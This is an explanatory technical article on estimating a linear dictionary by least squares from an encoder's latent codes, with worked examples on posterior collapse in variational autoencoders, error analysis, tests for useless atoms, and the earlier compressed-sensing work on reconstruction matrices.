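# Estimating a linear dictionary from an encoder's codes to see what each latent feature represents

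## What the method does and the terms it needs

A generative model learns from a collection of data, such as photographs, how to produce new items of the same kind. Many of these models build each item from a fairly short list of numbers, and estimating a linear dictionary is one way to find out what each number represents. The analyst runs a dataset through the part of the model that turns items into numbers, then uses ordinary least squares to fit the data as a weighted sum of fixed pictures, one per number. Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, did this for models of face photographs. Some of the pictures looked like noise, which they took as a sign that the corresponding numbers encoded nothing useful. The main question about the method is whether that inference is reliable.

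The *encoder* is the network or procedure that turns a data item into a *latent code*, a vector of numbers in which each coordinate is a *latent*. The *decoder*, or generator, turns a code back into a data item. In a linear model the decoder is a matrix, called a *dictionary*, and its columns are called *atoms*. Decoding means multiplying each atom by its latent and adding up the results. An atom has the same shape as a data item, so if the items are images, displaying an atom as an image shows what its latent adds to the picture.

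A deep decoder has no such columns. It passes the code through several layers with nonlinear steps in between, so the effect of one latent can depend on the values of all the others.

Much of the vocabulary comes from sparse coding, which approximates each item with only a few atoms from a large dictionary. Skretting's *Dictionary Learning Tools for Matlab* gives the example of a signal built from atoms 1, 4, 7 and 9, with every other coefficient at zero. In a *sparse code* like this one, most coordinates are exactly or nearly zero. Sparse coding usually learns the dictionary and the codes together by minimising the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the codes. Sparse coding is slow because every new item needs its own iterative search for a code. Fallah and Rozell turned to the variational autoencoder because they wanted a neural network that produces sparse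 codes in one pass.

### Variational autoencoders and posterior collapse

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives a distribution over codes for each item, whereas an ordinary encoder gives a single code. In the standard version, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. An item therefore has one *mean code*, μ, and any number of *sampled codes*, z. The model also has a *prior*, the distribution assumed for codes before an item is observed. This is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each latent, independent of the others.

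Training maximises the difference of two terms:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder gives the original item x a high probability, given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution q. If the decoder's noise is Gaussian, this means a small squared error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z). For one normal latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. At μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the divergence is about 0.82 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), so encoding an item this way is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

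For some latents, training pushes the encoder's distribution onto the prior. A latent is in *posterior collapse* when the two distributions match for every input. Its sampled code is then noise that doesn't depend on the input, and reconstruction is best when the decoder ignores it. An *unused latent* is one whose value carries no information about the input, so a latent in exact collapse is unused.

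Papers use "posterior collapse" slightly differently. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) reserves the term for models in which every latent collapses, and calls the more common partial case selective. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to a subset of latents, and *λ-VAE* (2026) also allows for partial or full convergence to the prior. The definition above applies to each latent separately.

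Trained networks rarely match the prior exactly, so deciding whether a latent has collapsed requires a threshold. Fallah and Rozell adopted a criterion from Lucas and colleagues: a latent counts as collapsed if its divergence from the prior stays below 0.01 on at least 95% of inputs. An older and simpler test counts a latent as active if the variance of its mean code across the dataset exceeds 0.01. The choice of this arbitrary-looking variance cutoff seems to matter little, since Clapham and colleagues trained 180 models of four kinds and found that it disagreed with their own entropy-based criterion on fewer than 1% of latents.

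They also found that they could still predict the class label and other properties of the input from the mean codes of collapsed latents, once they corrected for the tiny scale of the variation. The effect was strongest in models whose prior depends on the label. In an ordinary variational autoencoder of matched capacity, the collapsed latents predicted the label no better than chance. But a latent can pass every standard test for collapse and still carry information about the input, because the tests measure only how much the latent varies.

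The cause of collapse is easiest to see when the decoder is linear. Lucas and colleagues proved that the best linear variational autoencoder has scaled principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, as its decoder columns. If the data have variance v along a component and the decoder's noise has variance s², the column has length √(v − s²). The column shrinks as v falls towards s² and is zero below that point, so a collapsed latent has a blank column. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived a related threshold for deep models with Gaussian noise. In these models, the whole code collapses once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction.

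*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, 2023) shows that, whatever the architecture, the posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent is non-identifiable, meaning the data are equally probable whatever value the latent takes. In a deep decoder, this is a property of the whole function and does not show up as a blank column.

### The least-squares estimate

Take n data items, subtract the average item from each, and make them the columns of a matrix X. For 64-by-64 colour images X has 12,288 rows, one per pixel and colour channel. Run the same items through the encoder, subtract the average code, and make the codes the columns of a second matrix Z, with one row per latent. The task is to find the matrix A that minimises the total squared error

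‖X − AZ‖²

summed over all pixels and all items. The error is a quadratic function of the entries of A, so it is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives (X − AZ)Zᵀ = 0. In words, whatever the fit leaves over has no correlation with any latent. Rearranging gives AZZᵀ = XZᵀ, and if ZZᵀ has an inverse,

A = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹

This A is the *estimated dictionary*, as distinct from a *learned dictionary*, which is the trained decoder of a linear model. The regression uses only the data and the codes, not the model's decoder, although the decoder shaped the encoder during training.

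Fallah and Rozell print this same formula, which needs samples in columns, but their text stacks the samples in rows (and, by a misprint, fills the data matrix with z's). With samples in rows, the product XZᵀ is undefined unless an item and its code have the same length. Most software stores samples in rows, and the equivalent formula for that layout is (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX, which gives the atoms as rows too. Fallah and Rozell use sampled codes rather than mean codes.

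Centring the codes also matters because the formula has no constant term. For a single latent with mean m and variance v, centring the data but not the codes shortens the estimated atom to v/(v + m²) of its correct length.

The first factor, XZᵀ, largely determines the estimated dictionary. Its column for latent j is the sum of all data items, each multiplied by the value of latent j for that item. Items with a high value get positive weights, items with a low value get negative weights, and items near the average get weights close to zero. The column therefore shows how items at the two ends of the latent's range differ. If a latent is high for smiling faces and low for serious ones, the difference in mouths appears in the column, while hats and backgrounds mostly cancel.

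The second factor corrects for overlap between latents. ZZᵀ is n times the covariance matrix of the codes. If the latents are uncorrelated it is diagonal, and inverting it only divides each column by a number:

aⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖxₖ / Σₖ zⱼₖ²

Here xₖ is the k-th item and zⱼₖ is its value on latent j. So when the codes are uncorrelated, each atom is an average of the data weighted by the items' values on that atom's latent, and the other latents don't affect it.

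When codes are correlated, the plain code-weighted average for one latent also picks up contributions from the others. Suppose two latents each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the data are x = pz₁ + qz₂ for two pictures p and q. The code-weighted average is then p + 0.8q for the first latent and 0.8p + q for the second. The inverse recovers p by subtracting 0.8 times the second average from the first, which leaves 0.36p, and dividing by 0.36. In general, an atom equals the code-weighted average computed after replacing its latent with the part that the other latents cannot linearly predict.

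When that unpredicted part is small, the division in the correction magnifies any sampling noise in the average. With two latents, the noise variance of the atom grows by a factor of about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8, and about 50 at 0.99.

The formula doesn't use the fact that the data are images. Each pixel has a separate regression, so shuffling the pixels would shuffle the atoms in the same way and change nothing else. Any smooth, recognisable shape in an atom comes from the data and the codes.

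The linear variational autoencoder provides a check because the estimate can be compared with the decoder's true columns. At the optimum that Lucas and colleagues describe, the sampled codes are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so with enough data the formula returns those columns exactly. Mean codes give the same pictures, but each atom is longer by a factor of v/(v − s²), which becomes large for latents close to collapse. The choice of code therefore changes the *atom norm*, the length of the atom as a vector before any rescaling for display.

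### When the inverse does not exist

ZZᵀ has no inverse if some latent is constant over the dataset, if one latent is an exact linear combination of others, or if there are no more items than latents. The first case can occur here because, with mean codes, a latent in exact collapse is constant.

*Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010) gives the least-squares solution as A = XZ⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the code matrix. This form also covers these cases. When many dictionaries fit equally well, the pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest entries overall. A constant latent gets an atom of zeros, and two identical latents each get half of their combined contribution. Both answers are valid, but the equal split reflects the tie-breaking rule more than the model.

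The other remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖A‖² to the error for some small positive λ. The solution becomes

A = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, and this inverse always exists. With uncorrelated codes the penalty multiplies each atom by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the latent's squared values, so latents that barely vary shrink the most. That helps against magnified noise. It also means that a faint atom may reflect the penalty and the scale of the code more than any lack of content.

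Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, currently use the ridge form. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives an algebraically equivalent form as the best dictionary for a given set of codes. The derivation belongs to the theory of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into sparse combinations of atoms.

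### An older use of the formula

Signal processing researchers used the formula long before anyone applied it to deep generative models. Kjersti Engan and colleagues published the method of optimal directions in 1999, and Engan (2000) developed it in a doctoral thesis on signal compression. The method learns a dictionary for sparse coding by repeating three steps. In Skretting's description, it first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse code for every training item, then holds the codes fixed and computes the dictionary as XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ (in the notation used here), and finally rescales each atom to length 1. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives the same update, with the explicit assumption that the inverse exists.

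Estimating a dictionary for a trained encoder is the middle step of that loop, done once. In the method of optimal directions, the codes adapt to the dictionary on every round, so the two end up suited to each other. A trained encoder's codes stay fixed, and training fitted them to a nonlinear decoder. A linear dictionary may not reconstruct the data well from them, so the remaining error, ‖X − AZ‖², is worth reporting next to the pictures. Fallah and Rozell cite different earlier work, a 2010 paper on models of the brain by Isely, Hillar and Sommer. *Deciphering subsampled data* calls the same matrix a reconstruction matrix.

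### How to read an atom

An atom is the expected change in the data per unit of one latent, with the other latents held fixed, over this dataset. The estimate comes from a straight-line fit, so where the true relation is curved, the atom is the slope of the best line through it. Doubling every value of a latent halves its atom, because the change is measured per unit. The regression holds the other latents fixed by arithmetic, and if two latents nearly always move together, few items in the data show what one does alone.

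The estimate depends on the dataset because it describes how codes and images vary together in that dataset. Suppose people with dark hair mostly stand in front of dark backgrounds in a set of photographs, and one latent encodes hair colour but no latent encodes the background. The hair atom will then show a dark background too, even if changing that latent in the decoder would not change the background.

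## A constructed example with one unused latent

A dataset with four pixels per item is small enough to check every number by hand. Let each item be

x = z₁(1, 1, 0, 0) + e

where e is normal noise with standard deviation 0.5, independent in each pixel. Latent 1 brightens or darkens the first two pixels together. Latent 2 is independent of x, so it is unused. Both latents are standard normal, there are 10,000 items, and the analyst regresses the items on both latents without knowing which one matters.

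Trained variational autoencoders often have unused latents like the one in this example. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) defines the polarised regime, a typical state in which some latents carry precise values and the others hold only noise, which the decoder ignores.

With errors of typical size, the two atoms might come out as

atom 1 = (1.004, 0.997, −0.002, 0.006)

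atom 2 = (0.003, −0.006, 0.001, 0.007)

Atom 1 is close to the true picture, (1, 1, 0, 0). The true atom of latent 2 is all zeros, so everything in atom 2 is sampling error. In 10,000 items, two unrelated quantities correlate by chance at about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The noise in each pixel has standard deviation 0.5, so a chance correlation of 0.01 gives a slope of about 0.005. The norm of atom 2 is about 0.01, compared with 1.41 for atom 1.

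### Display scaling

The two norms differ by a factor of 140, but many ways of plotting atoms remove this difference. Plotting software often stretches each image to full contrast, which amounts to dividing each atom by its own largest entry. Atom 1 then becomes roughly (1, 0.99, 0, 0.01) and atom 2 becomes (0.43, −0.86, 0.14, 1). If zero is shown as mid-grey, both images reach full white. Atom 2 also has a nearly black pixel and looks like strong random noise.

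If both atoms are plotted on the same scale, atom 2 practically disappears. A standard screen has about 127 grey levels on either side of mid-grey, and the largest entry of atom 2 changes its pixel by less than one level. So the unused latent's picture looks noisy or blank depending on whether the atoms are scaled separately or together.

A shared scale also hides weak atoms that are real. If latent 2 had a true atom of (0, 0, 0.05, 0.05), its nonzero entries would be ten times the sampling error but would shift the pixels by only six grey levels. Sorting the atoms by magnitude, as Fallah and Rozell did, restores some of the missing information, but the order doesn't show whether the top atom is two or two hundred times as long as one in the middle.

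### The size of the error

The error can be worked out from the formula for the estimate. Write the data as X = AZ + E, where A holds the true atoms and E holds the residuals, meaning whatever the latents do not linearly explain. Substituting this into the least-squares formula gives

Â = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ = A + EZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹

where Â is the estimate. For a single atom, the error term is

âⱼ − aⱼ = Σₖ rⱼₖeₖ / Σₖ rⱼₖ²

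Here eₖ is the residual of item k, and rⱼₖ is the part of latent j's value on item k that the other latents cannot linearly predict. The error is therefore a weighted sum of residual images.

Suppose the residuals are independent of the codes and of one another, and all have the same covariance matrix C. Their variances then add up, and the weighted sum has covariance C/Σₖrⱼₖ². The sum of squares equals n · Var(zⱼ) · (1 − Rⱼ²), where Rⱼ² is the share of latent j's variance that the other latents linearly predict. So

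Cov(âⱼ) = C / [n · Var(zⱼ) · (1 − Rⱼ²)]

In the example, C is 0.25 in each pixel, with no correlation between pixels. The variance of the error in each pixel is therefore 0.25 / (10,000 × 1 × 1) = 0.000025, and its standard deviation is 0.005. Over four pixels, the norm of the error is about √4 × 0.005 = 0.01.

The table shows the formula's results for several versions of latent 2. In every version, latent 2 adds nothing to the data beyond what latent 1 explains.

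| Latent 2 | Error per pixel | Typical atom norm |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1, uncorrelated with latent 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Variance 1, correlation 0.9 with latent 1 | 0.0115 | 0.023 |
| Variance 0.01, uncorrelated with latent 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Variance 0.0001, uncorrelated with latent 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With a correlation of 0.9, R² is 0.81, so only 19% of latent 2's variance is not explained by latent 1, and the error grows by a factor of 2.3. Latent 2 isn't strictly unused, since its value predicts latent 1 fairly well and so carries some information about the input. Its atom is still noise because latent 2 adds nothing once latent 1 is in the regression. A noise-like atom can therefore belong to a redundant latent as well as an unused one. The plain code-weighted average, which leaves out the inverse, helps distinguish the two cases because it gives about (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0) for the redundant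 latent and noise for a truly unused one.

A rarely active latent might have a variance of 0.01, for instance if it equals 1 or −1 on 1% of the items and zero on the rest. Only 100 images then contribute to its atom, and 0.5/√100 is 0.05. The same happens to latents that matter a great deal to a few items. If a latent marks sunglasses and only 20 of 10,000 photographs have them, its atom is the average of those 20 photographs minus the average of the others, which includes whatever else the 20 happen to share. Such an atom can look noisy even though the latent is useful, and more data would make it clearer.

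The formula is too optimistic if the items are not independent. Ten photographs of one person hold less information than photographs of ten people, so the effective n is smaller than the number of files. The formula can also be wrong when the residuals are larger for extreme values of the latent, which is likely if the true relation is curved.

### What a useless atom looks like

The matrix C in the formula contains the correlations between pixels as well as their variances, so an atom's errors have the same spatial pattern as the residuals. If the noise in pixels 3 and 4 has a correlation of 0.95, the errors in those two pixels of atom 2 do too, and a typical result would be (0.003, −0.006, 0.006, 0.007). At full contrast this shows two bright pixels side by side, which are easy to mistake for a feature.

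Sparse coding researchers often *whiten* image patches before training, filtering them so that neighbouring pixels are no longer correlated. A useless atom then looks like fine grain. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values and usually similar residuals, so a useless atom tends to have smooth blotches of light and dark. If the photographs show aligned faces, the residuals are probably largest around the hair and the background, and a useless atom could even have a faint outline of a head.

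The other latents also affect the texture. Broad, smooth patterns account for most of the variance in photographs, so a regression with many good latents removes them and leaves finer detail in the residuals. This may help explain why Fallah and Rozell saw atoms that resembled noise in a face model with 512 latents. Many useless atoms will have visible structure, so its absence is not a reliable way to identify them.

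### Mean codes and sampled codes

A variance of 0.0001 is about right for the mean code of a collapsed latent. In *Be More Active!*, Bonheme and Grzes (2021) compared mean and sampled codes in 9,000 trained variational autoencoders, covering five training methods and six image datasets. They classified each latent as active, passive (collapsed), or mixed, meaning active for some inputs and passive for others. In a model trained on simple drawn shapes, the mean code of one passive latent stayed between about −0.02 and 0.03 over 10,000 inputs, while its sampled code spread out like a standard normal variable.

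If the mean code has a standard deviation of 0.01, regression on mean codes gives the last row of the table. The useless atom has errors of 0.5 per pixel and a norm of about 1, not far below the real atom's 1.41. Clapham and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 0.0062 for deeply collapsed latents. At that value, the error is about 0.81 per pixel and the norm is 1.6, so sorting by norm would rank the useless atom above the real one.

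Sampled codes avoid this because the encoder adds noise with a variance near 1 to every collapsed latent. The variance in the formula is then about 1, and the error returns to 0.005. Multiplying each mean-code atom by the standard deviation of its latent has a similar effect. This gives the change in the data per standard deviation of the latent, which for the useless atom is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per pixel.

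Mean codes have a second problem that rescaling doesn't solve. The small variations of a collapsed latent are not always random. Bonheme and Grzes found that passive latents often correlate with other latents in mean codes but not in sampled ones. They point out that training pushes the mean codes of these latents towards zero but doesn't push them to be uncorrelated. In models from Clapham and colleagues, the average correlation between a passive latent and the others was 0.17 to 0.23 in size, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 among active latents.

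The variations can also carry information that the active latents lack, such as class labels. Clapham and colleagues trained models with label-dependent priors on photographs of toys, then predicted the labels from the latents. Accuracy rose from 63.8% with the active latents alone to 96.7% with the rescaled collapsed latents added, but was 61.2% with random noise of the same scale in their place. With sampled codes, the collapsed latents predicted the labels no better than chance.

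In the four-pixel example, suppose the mean code of latent 2 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2 with the noise in pixel 3. Atom 2's entry for that pixel is then the slope 0.2 × 0.5/0.01 = 10, about 20 times its standard error. The atom is large and would be nearly the same in another sample, even though the decoder ignores latent 2. Regression on sampled codes gives an entry of 0.001, a fifth of its standard error, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

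### What sampling does to a used latent

For latents that the model does use, sampling makes the atom shorter. The random draw adds variance to the code but no extra relation to the data, so the slope shrinks by the factor

Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + σ²]

where μ is the mean code and σ² is the variance of the sampling noise, taken here as the same for every item. If half of the code's variance is sampling noise, the atom has half the length it would have with mean codes.

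The shorter atom can be the right one. For the four-pixel data, the ideal linear encoder gives latent 1 a mean code with variance 8/9 and sampling noise with variance 1/9. Regression on mean codes returns (1.125, 1.125, 0, 0), while regression on sampled codes returns (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the decoder's own column. This fits the analysis by Lucas and colleagues. The decoder receives sampled codes during training, so its columns measure the change in output per unit of the sampled code.

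The difference is often tiny for clearly used latents. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2023) lists the encoder variances of a model trained on synthetic data. The six active latents have variances of at most about 0.014, and the others have variances of 1. If the total variance of a code is about 1, sampling shortens the active latents' atoms by at most about 1.4%.

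Mixed latents can lose much more. Suppose a latent affects only a tenth of the items, with variance 1 among them, and its sampled code is pure noise of variance 1 on the rest. Regression on mean codes recovers the full atom, while regression on sampled codes recovers one a tenth as long. That length may still be well above the sampling error, but the atom would rank low in a list sorted by length.

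Sampled codes therefore seem safer for finding unused latents, and mean codes give a sharper estimate for the used ones. Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing the passive latents before feeding mean codes to methods that are sensitive to near-zero or correlated features, and least squares is such a method. They counted a latent as passive if its encoder variance stayed within 0.1 of 1 across the data. Passive latents can make up a large part of the dictionary. In face models with 500 latents, Lucas and colleagues found that between zero and about 81% of the latents collapsed, depending on how they set the decoder's noise variance.

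### Tests for a useless atom

The simplest check compares an atom's squared norm with the value expected from sampling error alone. For an unused latent, that expected value is the sum of the residual variances over all pixels, divided by n · Var(zⱼ) · (1 − Rⱼ²). All of these quantities come from the original regression except Rⱼ², which comes from regressing zⱼ on the other latents. In the example, the expected value is 0.0001. The squared norm of atom 1 is about 2, or 20,000 times the expected value, while that of atom 2 is 0.95 times the expected value.

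A fixed cutoff on the norm is hard to justify because the norm grows with the number of pixels. An error of 0.005 in each pixel value gives a norm of 0.01 with four pixels, but 0.55 with the 12,288 values of a 64-by-64 colour image.

For a useless atom, the ratio scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/p), where p is the number of independent pixels. With 12,288 independent pixels, that is about 1%. Blotchy residuals have far fewer effectively independent pixels, perhaps 20, which raises the scatter to about 30%, so a ratio of 1.5 would be weak evidence of a real atom. Testing many latents also produces false positives. If all 512 latents of a model were unused, about 26 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

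In a *split-half check*, which needs no formula for the error, the analyst randomly divides the items into two halves, estimates the dictionary on each, and correlates the two estimates of every atom. Both halves use the same encoder, so it is clear which atoms correspond. In the example, the two estimates of atom 1 correlate at almost exactly 1. For a useless atom, the correlation is zero on average. If a real atom has the same norm as its sampling error in the full dataset, the expected correlation is about 1/3, because halving the data doubles the error variance.

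Four pixels are too few for this check, since two sets of four random numbers often have a correlation of 0.5 or more. In large images with independent errors, chance correlations are around 0.01, but they can easily reach 0.2 if the residuals are blotchy. Photographs of the same person should all go into the same half, or the two estimates will share some of their noise.

*Shuffling* shows what a useless atom would look like in this dataset. The analyst randomly reassigns one latent's values among the images and refits the regression with the other latents unchanged. The shuffled latent keeps its distribution, including any rare large values, but has no relation to the images. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of atom norms to compare with the real atom's norm. The shuffled atoms, viewed as images, have the texture of the residuals, so the analyst can also see whether the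 blotches in the real atom differ from those produced by chance.

Plain shuffling gives a misleading baseline when latents are correlated, because it also removes the latent's correlation with the others. In the version of the example with a correlation of 0.9, the unused latent's atom has a norm of about 0.023, while the shuffled versions have norms of about 0.01, so the latent would wrongly appear useful. The analyst can avoid this by shuffling only the part of the latent that the others do not predict.

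All three tests measure how the codes relate to the data, without using the decoder. The collapsed latent with an entry of 10 in pixel 3 would pass all three if the analyst used mean codes, even though the decoder ignores it. A latent that acts nonlinearly can fail all three and still matter if its effects average out to a slope of zero.

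## Sparse codes learned from compressed image patches

Fallah and Rozell credit the least-squares estimate to a 2020 paper they wrote with two others and to the 2010 paper by Isely and colleagues. Both papers are in theoretical neuroscience and used the estimate to help answer a question about how brain areas communicate. The fibres connecting two areas are often far fewer than the neurons in either area, so the receiving area gets a compressed signal. Genes are also unlikely to specify the exact wiring, so the receiving area has to learn a code without information about how the fibres mixed the signal.

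In the models, the signal is an image patch x, and the fibres are represented by a matrix Φ with fewer rows than columns. The receiving area gets y = Φx. If Φ is a dense random matrix, each entry of y is a sum of all the pixels with random weights. The area then learns a sparse code z and a dictionary Θ for y by ordinary sparse coding, without using x or Φ.

The approach builds on compressed sensing, a signal-processing method that recovers a signal x from compressed measurements y = Φx when x is a sparse combination of known atoms. The atoms are the columns of a dictionary Ψ, so x = Ψa for a sparse code a. In compressed sensing, the user knows both Φ and Ψ. The receiving area has access to neither, so it cannot rebuild the image, but it may still be able to find the sparse code.

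The learned dictionary Θ gives little idea of what such a code represents. If learning goes well, each of its columns is Φψ, the compressed version of a true atom ψ. Each entry of Φψ is a random mix of all of ψ's pixels, so the column looks like noise even when ψ is a clean edge. Recovering ψ from Φψ alone is also impossible, because many images compress to the same column. For example, if Φ added two pixels together, a column equal to 1 could come from (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2).

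The solution was to let the analyst see some uncompressed patches. The analyst compresses them, finds their codes with the trained model, and relates the original patches to those codes. The model never learns from the uncompressed patches.

### Plain averages

In *Adaptive Compressed Sensing*, Coulter, Hillar and colleagues (2009) took whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes and compressed each patch's 144 pixel values to 60 numbers. They coded these numbers with 432 units, three times as many as there were pixels, and each unit's activity is one latent. To see what a unit represented, they multiplied each patch by the unit's activity for that patch and averaged the products. This average is the factor XZᵀ from the least-squares formula divided by the number of patches, and it leaves out the formula's inverse.

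The researchers compared these averages with the units' input weights, which in pixel space are the columns of ΦᵀΘ. The weights looked shapeless and noisy, while the averages were smooth and resembled the atoms that sparse coding finds in uncompressed patches. When they trained a model without compression, the weights and averages looked the same.

The noise in the weights comes from the random mixing. If Θ = ΦΨ, the weights are ΦᵀΦΨ, so each true atom is mixed twice, first by Φ and then by Φᵀ. For a dense Gaussian Φ with 60 rows and 144 columns, suitably scaled, the result is the true atom plus random noise with about 1.5 times the atom's norm. The averages avoid this noise because they combine the original patches.

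Coulter and colleagues also proved that the averages match the weights up to scale when there is no compression, and almost never match them when a random matrix compresses the data. They assumed that the codes reproduce the compressed data exactly and that the units are uncorrelated, so leaving out the inverse changes only the lengths of the atoms.

### The reconstruction matrix

A year later, Isely and colleagues added the inverse, which gives the full estimated dictionary. They called this the reconstruction matrix (RM). Physiologists usually regress in the opposite direction, predicting a neuron's response from the stimulus.

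ZZᵀ has an inverse even though the 432 units outnumber the 60 numbers in the compressed signal. The search for a sparse code is nonlinear, so the codes can vary in more than 60 independent directions. If the codes were linear functions of the 60 numbers, they could vary in at most 60 independent directions, and ZZᵀ would have no inverse.

The learned and estimated dictionaries have a simple relation. Suppose learning has converged, so that Θ is the least-squares dictionary for the compressed data Y = ΦX, given the codes. Then

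Θ = YZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ = ΦXZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ = Φ · RM

Compressing the estimated atoms therefore gives back the model's own columns. Isely and colleagues state this as a theorem for random compression, which holds if learning converges on a dictionary that gives sparse codes and ZZᵀ is invertible. In practice the relation is approximate, because the analyst computes RM from a finite sample of patches and because the sparsity penalty shrinks the codes, so the regression makes the atoms slightly longer.

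The learning step changes a column of Θ only when its unit is active, so a unit that is never active keeps its initial random column. The columns of used units also look random, so nobody could tell them apart by eye. In the estimated dictionary, a used unit gets a picture, while a unit that is always zero gets a blank atom if the analyst uses the pseudo-inverse.

Atom norms, however, are a poor measure of a unit's importance in this model. Isely and colleagues rescaled every column of Θ to length 1 after each learning step. A dense random Φ changes the length of every picture by nearly the same factor, typically to within about 6% with 128 measurements. The atoms of common and rare units therefore have about the same length, so sorting them by norm, as Fallah and Rozell did for faces, would not show which units matter most.

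### When the estimate recovers the true atoms

Isely and colleagues state a second theorem, that RM contains the atoms of the true dictionary Ψ, up to order and scale, if the patches are sparse combinations of those atoms and learning converges on a dictionary that gives sparse codes. The 2010 paper gives no proof and refers only to "mild hypotheses".

The missing conditions are those that ensure two sparse codings of the same data differ only in the order and scale of their atoms. Order and scale can never be recovered, because swapping two atoms along with their latents, or doubling an atom and halving its latent, leaves the data unchanged. Hillar and Sommer (2011) worked out such conditions in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Their main requirement is the *spark condition*. If k is the largest number of active atoms in a patch, the condition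 for compressed patches is that two different codes with at most k active atoms never give the same y. Equivalently, any 2k columns of ΦΨ are linearly independent. If k is 8, this takes at least 16 measurements.

The theorem on RM follows from the uniqueness of the codes. If the codes are unique, every learned code z is the true code a with its entries reordered and rescaled. Since x = Ψa, x is also an exact linear function of z, and its coefficients are the atoms of Ψ in the new order and scale. The least-squares fit therefore has zero error and, if ZZᵀ is invertible, returns these atoms. The proof requires x to be linear in the code, so it does not cover the face models, which have nonlinear decoders.

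Hillar and Sommer's guarantees also require a lot of data. One requires k + 1 random examples of every combination of k atoms. With 256 atoms and eight active at a time, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so the theorem requires about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ patches. That many patches is sufficient but probably not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that experiments succeed with far fewer.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the guarantee to noisy data, showing that the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to the noise. They also showed that the data need not contain every combination of atoms. For 256 atoms, 256 well-chosen combinations are enough, although the proof requires about 7 × 10¹⁷ patches in total. In small simulations, recovery was almost certain with a small fraction of the samples the theory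 requires.

Their theorem also covers a learned dictionary with more atoms than the true one, which matters for a model that may have unused latents. Suppose there are 256 true atoms, each belonging to eight of the combinations in the data, and the learned dictionary has ten extra atoms. The theorem then guarantees that the learned dictionary contains at least 186 of the true atoms, up to the noise. It does not determine what the remaining learned atoms look like.

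These results describe ideal codes, which a fast encoder may not find. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data with 768 dimensions and 4,096 true atoms. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds, then matched the atoms within each pair. For a standard design, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms was only 0.61 (1 means the same direction), and the sets of active atoms overlapped by 11%.

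Allowing negative coefficients raised the similarity to 0.94, but the overlap only to 49%. A slower search with the same dictionaries reached 91% overlap, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the encoder. Both measures rose above 0.99 when Nelson and colleagues used an encoder that refines its code in five steps and added a penalty to keep jointly active atoms distinct. On activations from real networks, however, runs of this design agreed less with each other than runs of the standard one.

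An estimated dictionary depends entirely on the codes, so inconsistent codes are a problem even if the model's own dictionary is good. Isely and colleagues found each code by an iterative search, which is closer to the ideal than the one-pass network that Fallah and Rozell used.

### Tests with known dictionaries

Isely and colleagues first tested RM on artificial patches of 16 by 16 pixels, built from three known dictionaries. In the first dictionary, each atom was a single bright pixel. The second contained the wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform. The third was learned by sparse coding of natural images, and its atoms resembled *Gabor functions*, which are short striped patterns that fade towards the edges.

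The researchers made each patch by adding together eight randomly chosen atoms, each with weight 1. They then used a random Gaussian matrix to compress the patch's 256 pixel values to 128 measurements. A separate model learned a sparse code for each of the three datasets. The researchers computed RM from 10,000 uncompressed patches and their codes. In all three cases, the columns of RM closely resembled the true atoms, but in a different order.

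They also reconstructed 1,000 test patches by multiplying the codes by RM. The signal-to-noise ratio is the energy of the patches divided by the energy of the reconstruction error, expressed in decibels, where each 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

| True dictionary | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error as a share of signal energy |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 34.05 dB | 0.039% |
| Cosine patterns | 47.05 dB | 0.002% |
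| Gabor-like atoms | 36.38 dB | 0.023% |

For the cosine patterns, 95.4% of the codes had exactly the right eight active atoms. Setting small coefficients to zero raised this to 100%, so the only mistakes were small coefficients on atoms that should have been inactive.

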